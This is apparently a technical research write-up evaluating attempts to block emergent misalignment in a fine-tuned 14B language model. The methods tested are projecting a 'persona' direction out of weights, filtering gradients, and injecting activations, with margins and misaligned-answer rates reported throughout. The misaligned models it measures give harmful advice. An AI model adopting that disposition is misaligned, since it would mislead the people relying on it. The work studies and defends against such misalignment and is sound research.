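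Nadaf tried to make the model less inclined to be harmful without affecting its ability to write villains on request. The method was to find one direction for the harmful disposition and another for villain writing in the original model, remove the villain-writing part from the disposition direction, and project the remainder out of six weight matrices. The misalignment margin fell by 0.23 nats, but the margin for writing villains fell by 0.46. The difference between these drops could easily be noise, so there is no sign that the edit was selective.

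Nadaf took three public models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and sports advice and split each model's weight update into the part that writes along the persona subspace and the rest, then deleted the persona part. Fine-tuning had raised the misalignment margin by about 30 nats in each model, and the deletion lowered it by 0.03 to 0.15 nats.

This is because the persona part made up only about 0.3% of each update. If this is a share of squared size, like Nadaf's similar measurements, an update unrelated to the persona would have about 12/5,120, or 0.23%, along those 12 directions. In that case, training had changed the misaligned models' weights hardly more along the persona directions than along random ones.

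Nadaf projected the persona subspace out of six matrices in the original model, then added the persona direction to its activations at increasing strengths. The edited model crossed the misalignment threshold at the same strength as the unedited one, although it should have needed a higher strength if the edit had removed the persona. Past the threshold, it responded about 21% more steeply than the unedited model. Adding a random direction never brought the model to the threshold.

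When Nadaf extracted the persona direction again from the edited model, about 97% of it lay inside the subspace that the edit was meant to clear. The model had not relearned the persona, because there was no training after the edit. The edit changed only six of the 96 matrices that write to the residual stream. The other 90 could still write the persona, as could the token embeddings.

The injection test has a further weakness because it puts the persona direction straight into the activations. An edit that stopped every matrix from *writing* the persona might still leave later layers able to respond to it. The edit would then fail the test even though the model could no longer produce the persona itself. The 97% figure is better evidence because it comes from the model's own activations.

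Nadaf also tested whether an inoculation-style prompt would bring back the misalignment in this edited model. The margin crossed the threshold according to the paper's main text but not according to its appendix, so this test is weak evidence either way.

The three failures amount to one piece of evidence, because all the edits assumed that a direction found in the activations is also the right direction to delete from the matrices' outputs. Nadaf acknowledges this. None of the three tests generated answers for a judge to score, so they can't show how the edited models would behave in conversation.

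### What the weight block could have prevented

The 0.3% figure probably explains why filtering the weight gradient had no effect during training. If the protected run resembled the public models, the filter removed only a few thousandths of what the update would have written. We would expect such a small change to have little effect, whether or not weight constraints can work in general.

The persona can still reach the activations by other routes, as in the earlier toy example, and only the activation projection catches it there.

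The activation runs trained all seven kinds of matrix in each layer, while the weight runs trained only two. Training those two without a filter still produced 26.7% misaligned answers, so there was still plenty of misalignment to prevent. The filtered model also learned the narrow task as well as the unfiltered one, at 81.9% compared with 80.1%. These results make the difference in trained matrices less of a problem, but we can't tell whether the activation projection would also reach 0.0% if only those two kinds were trainable.

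### Directions taken from misaligned models' weights

Nadaf also tried a subspace built from weight updates. It came from the same three public misaligned models:

1. Take the directions that each model's LoRA update writes to the residual stream in the middle half of the layers.
2. Use SVD to keep the four leading directions for each model.
3. Combine the three sets and keep the eight leading directions.

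Nadaf then fine-tuned the original model on reckless financial advice again and filtered these eight directions out of the gradient of $B$ in all 96 matrices. This time, without the filter, 17.1% of the squared size of the $B$ matrices lay in the subspace, compared with 0.16% expected by chance. The filter lowered that to 0.08%. Adam rescaled the gradient after filtering, which could have moved the update back into the blocked directions, but this measurement shows that little of it moved back.

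The in-character margin in the table measures the ability to write a bad character on request:

| Directions blocked | Misalignment margin | In-character margin | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −34.61 | 9.31 | 22.6% |
| Shared by the misaligned models | −35.15 | 3.50 | 20.9% |
| Random | −34.76 | 9.56 | Not scored |

The filter lowered the misalignment margin by 0.541 nats, compared with 0.149 for random directions. A one-sided test that treated all 195 test items as separate gave a p-value of 0.033. However, many of those items repeat the same question with different answers, and elsewhere Nadaf averages the items for each question first. Averaging that way here, across 75 questions, gives a drop of 0.647 nats and a p-value of 0.052. The evidence that the filter had any effect is therefore borderline, and each version was trained only once.

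The effect is also small. On the same 195 items, Nadaf measured a margin of −79.4 for the original model, so fine-tuning had raised the margin by roughly 45 nats and the filter reversed about 1% of that. This comparison is rough because the two measurements come from different experiments. Fine-tuning on insecure code labeled as educational also raised the margin by about 35 nats, so most of the rise evidently isn't specific to harmful data, and the 1% figure may understate the filter's effect on misalignment. But the share of misaligned answers also fell only slightly, from 22.6% to 20.9%.

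The loss of the model's ability to write in character was much clearer than the reduction in misalignment. The in-character margin fell by 62%, but stayed almost unchanged when random directions were blocked. Nadaf had decided in advance that the reduction in misalignment should exceed the loss of this ability, and it did not. Both margins are higher when the model is more likely to produce text that a bad character might write, so the filter may have made such text less likely in every context.

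### Are those directions about misalignment?

Besides being misaligned, the three public models all learned to give short pieces of advice, using the same training recipe and the same starting model. Their updates could overlap for any of these reasons. One of them was trained on risky financial advice, which was also the subject of the run Nadaf used to test the filter, so some of the 17.1% may reflect learning to talk about finance.

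Updates may share directions even when their tasks have little in common. *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (2025) analyzed 500 LoRA updates for Mistral-7B, each trained on a different task, and found that 16 or fewer directions contained most of the information in every layer. If the same is true of Qwen, any three fine-tuned models would share some leading directions, and blocking those directions would interfere with every kind of fine-tuning.

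When Nadaf moved the original model's weights slightly along the eight shared directions, the curvature of the change in its predictions was about seven times as large as for random directions. This also suggests that blocking the shared directions could easily do more than blocking random ones simply because they affect the model's predictions more, even if they had no special connection to misalignment. Similarly, Ponkshe and colleagues found that the leading directions of safety training affected mathematics as well as harmfulness.

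Testing a subspace built the same way from harmless fine-tunes would help settle this, but Nadaf lists that test among the measurements the study did not make.

### What a fair weight-space test would need

A fair test would start with weight directions chosen for their effect on the persona. Nadaf suggests finding them by backpropagation. Let $u$ be a persona direction and let $r = u \cdot h$ be the amount of it in the activations $h$ at some layer. For each earlier weight matrix $W$, the gradient $\partial r/\partial W$ is the direction of change that would increase $r$ fastest. Nadaf calls this the functional pullback and estimates that it takes one backward pass per prompt, but has not implemented it.

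In the toy example, blocking only $d$ left the route through $e$ open, but blocking the pullback would close both routes. Writing 1 unit along either direction raises the final amount of $d$ by 1, so the pullback at the earlier layer points along $d + e$. Without the block, training would also write along $d + e$, so projecting that direction out removes the entire update.

In a real model, the pullback would be accurate only near the weights where the developer computed it. Related measurements by Nadaf suggest that this matters. At the starting weights, the first training step on insecure code had a cosine similarity of 0.019 with the gradient of the misalignment margin. The complete updates of the three misaligned models had similarities of only 0.003 to 0.004 with that gradient, lower than the 0.024 for a first step on ordinary chat data. So the direction that raises misalignment fastest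 at the start is a poor predictor of where training ends up, and a developer would probably have to recompute the pullback during training.

The alternative is to keep using the updates of misaligned models but remove what they share with those of harmless models. Each harmful model would need a harmless counterpart with the same format, subject and training recipe. Good medical advice data already exists to pair with the bad medical advice, but Nadaf found no harmless financial or sports data of comparable origin, so somebody would have to create it. The test should also use a subject that was not used to build the subspace, for example by deriving the directions from medicine and sports and training on finance.

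The controls need to match how much the model uses the blocked directions. The weight control should use random directions adjusted to contain the same share of the update, since ordinary random directions contain about a hundredth as much. The activation block needs a similar control. Both blocks should run with the same trainable matrices, data and random seeds, and the weight block should act on the step Adam produces.

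The strength of the block also matters. Nadaf planned a run that would have removed 80% of the component along the shared update directions but didn't carry it out. Testing a range of strengths could show whether misalignment falls before the ability to write bad characters does, or the two always fall together.

The narrow task needs a score separate from the alignment judge's. The task could be writing insecure code, since a program can check for security holes, or a harmless habit such as the capital letters in Grant and colleagues' experiments. All of Nadaf's results come from LoRA training of one 14-billion-parameter model, so the test would also need to include other models and full fine-tuning, which can change the weights in many more directions.

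If a pullback recomputed during training prevented misalignment about as well as the activation projection, the choice of weight directions would explain most of the gap between 0.0% and 26.6%. If the recomputed pullback failed while the activation projection still worked under the same conditions, that would be much better evidence that a block has to act on the activations.
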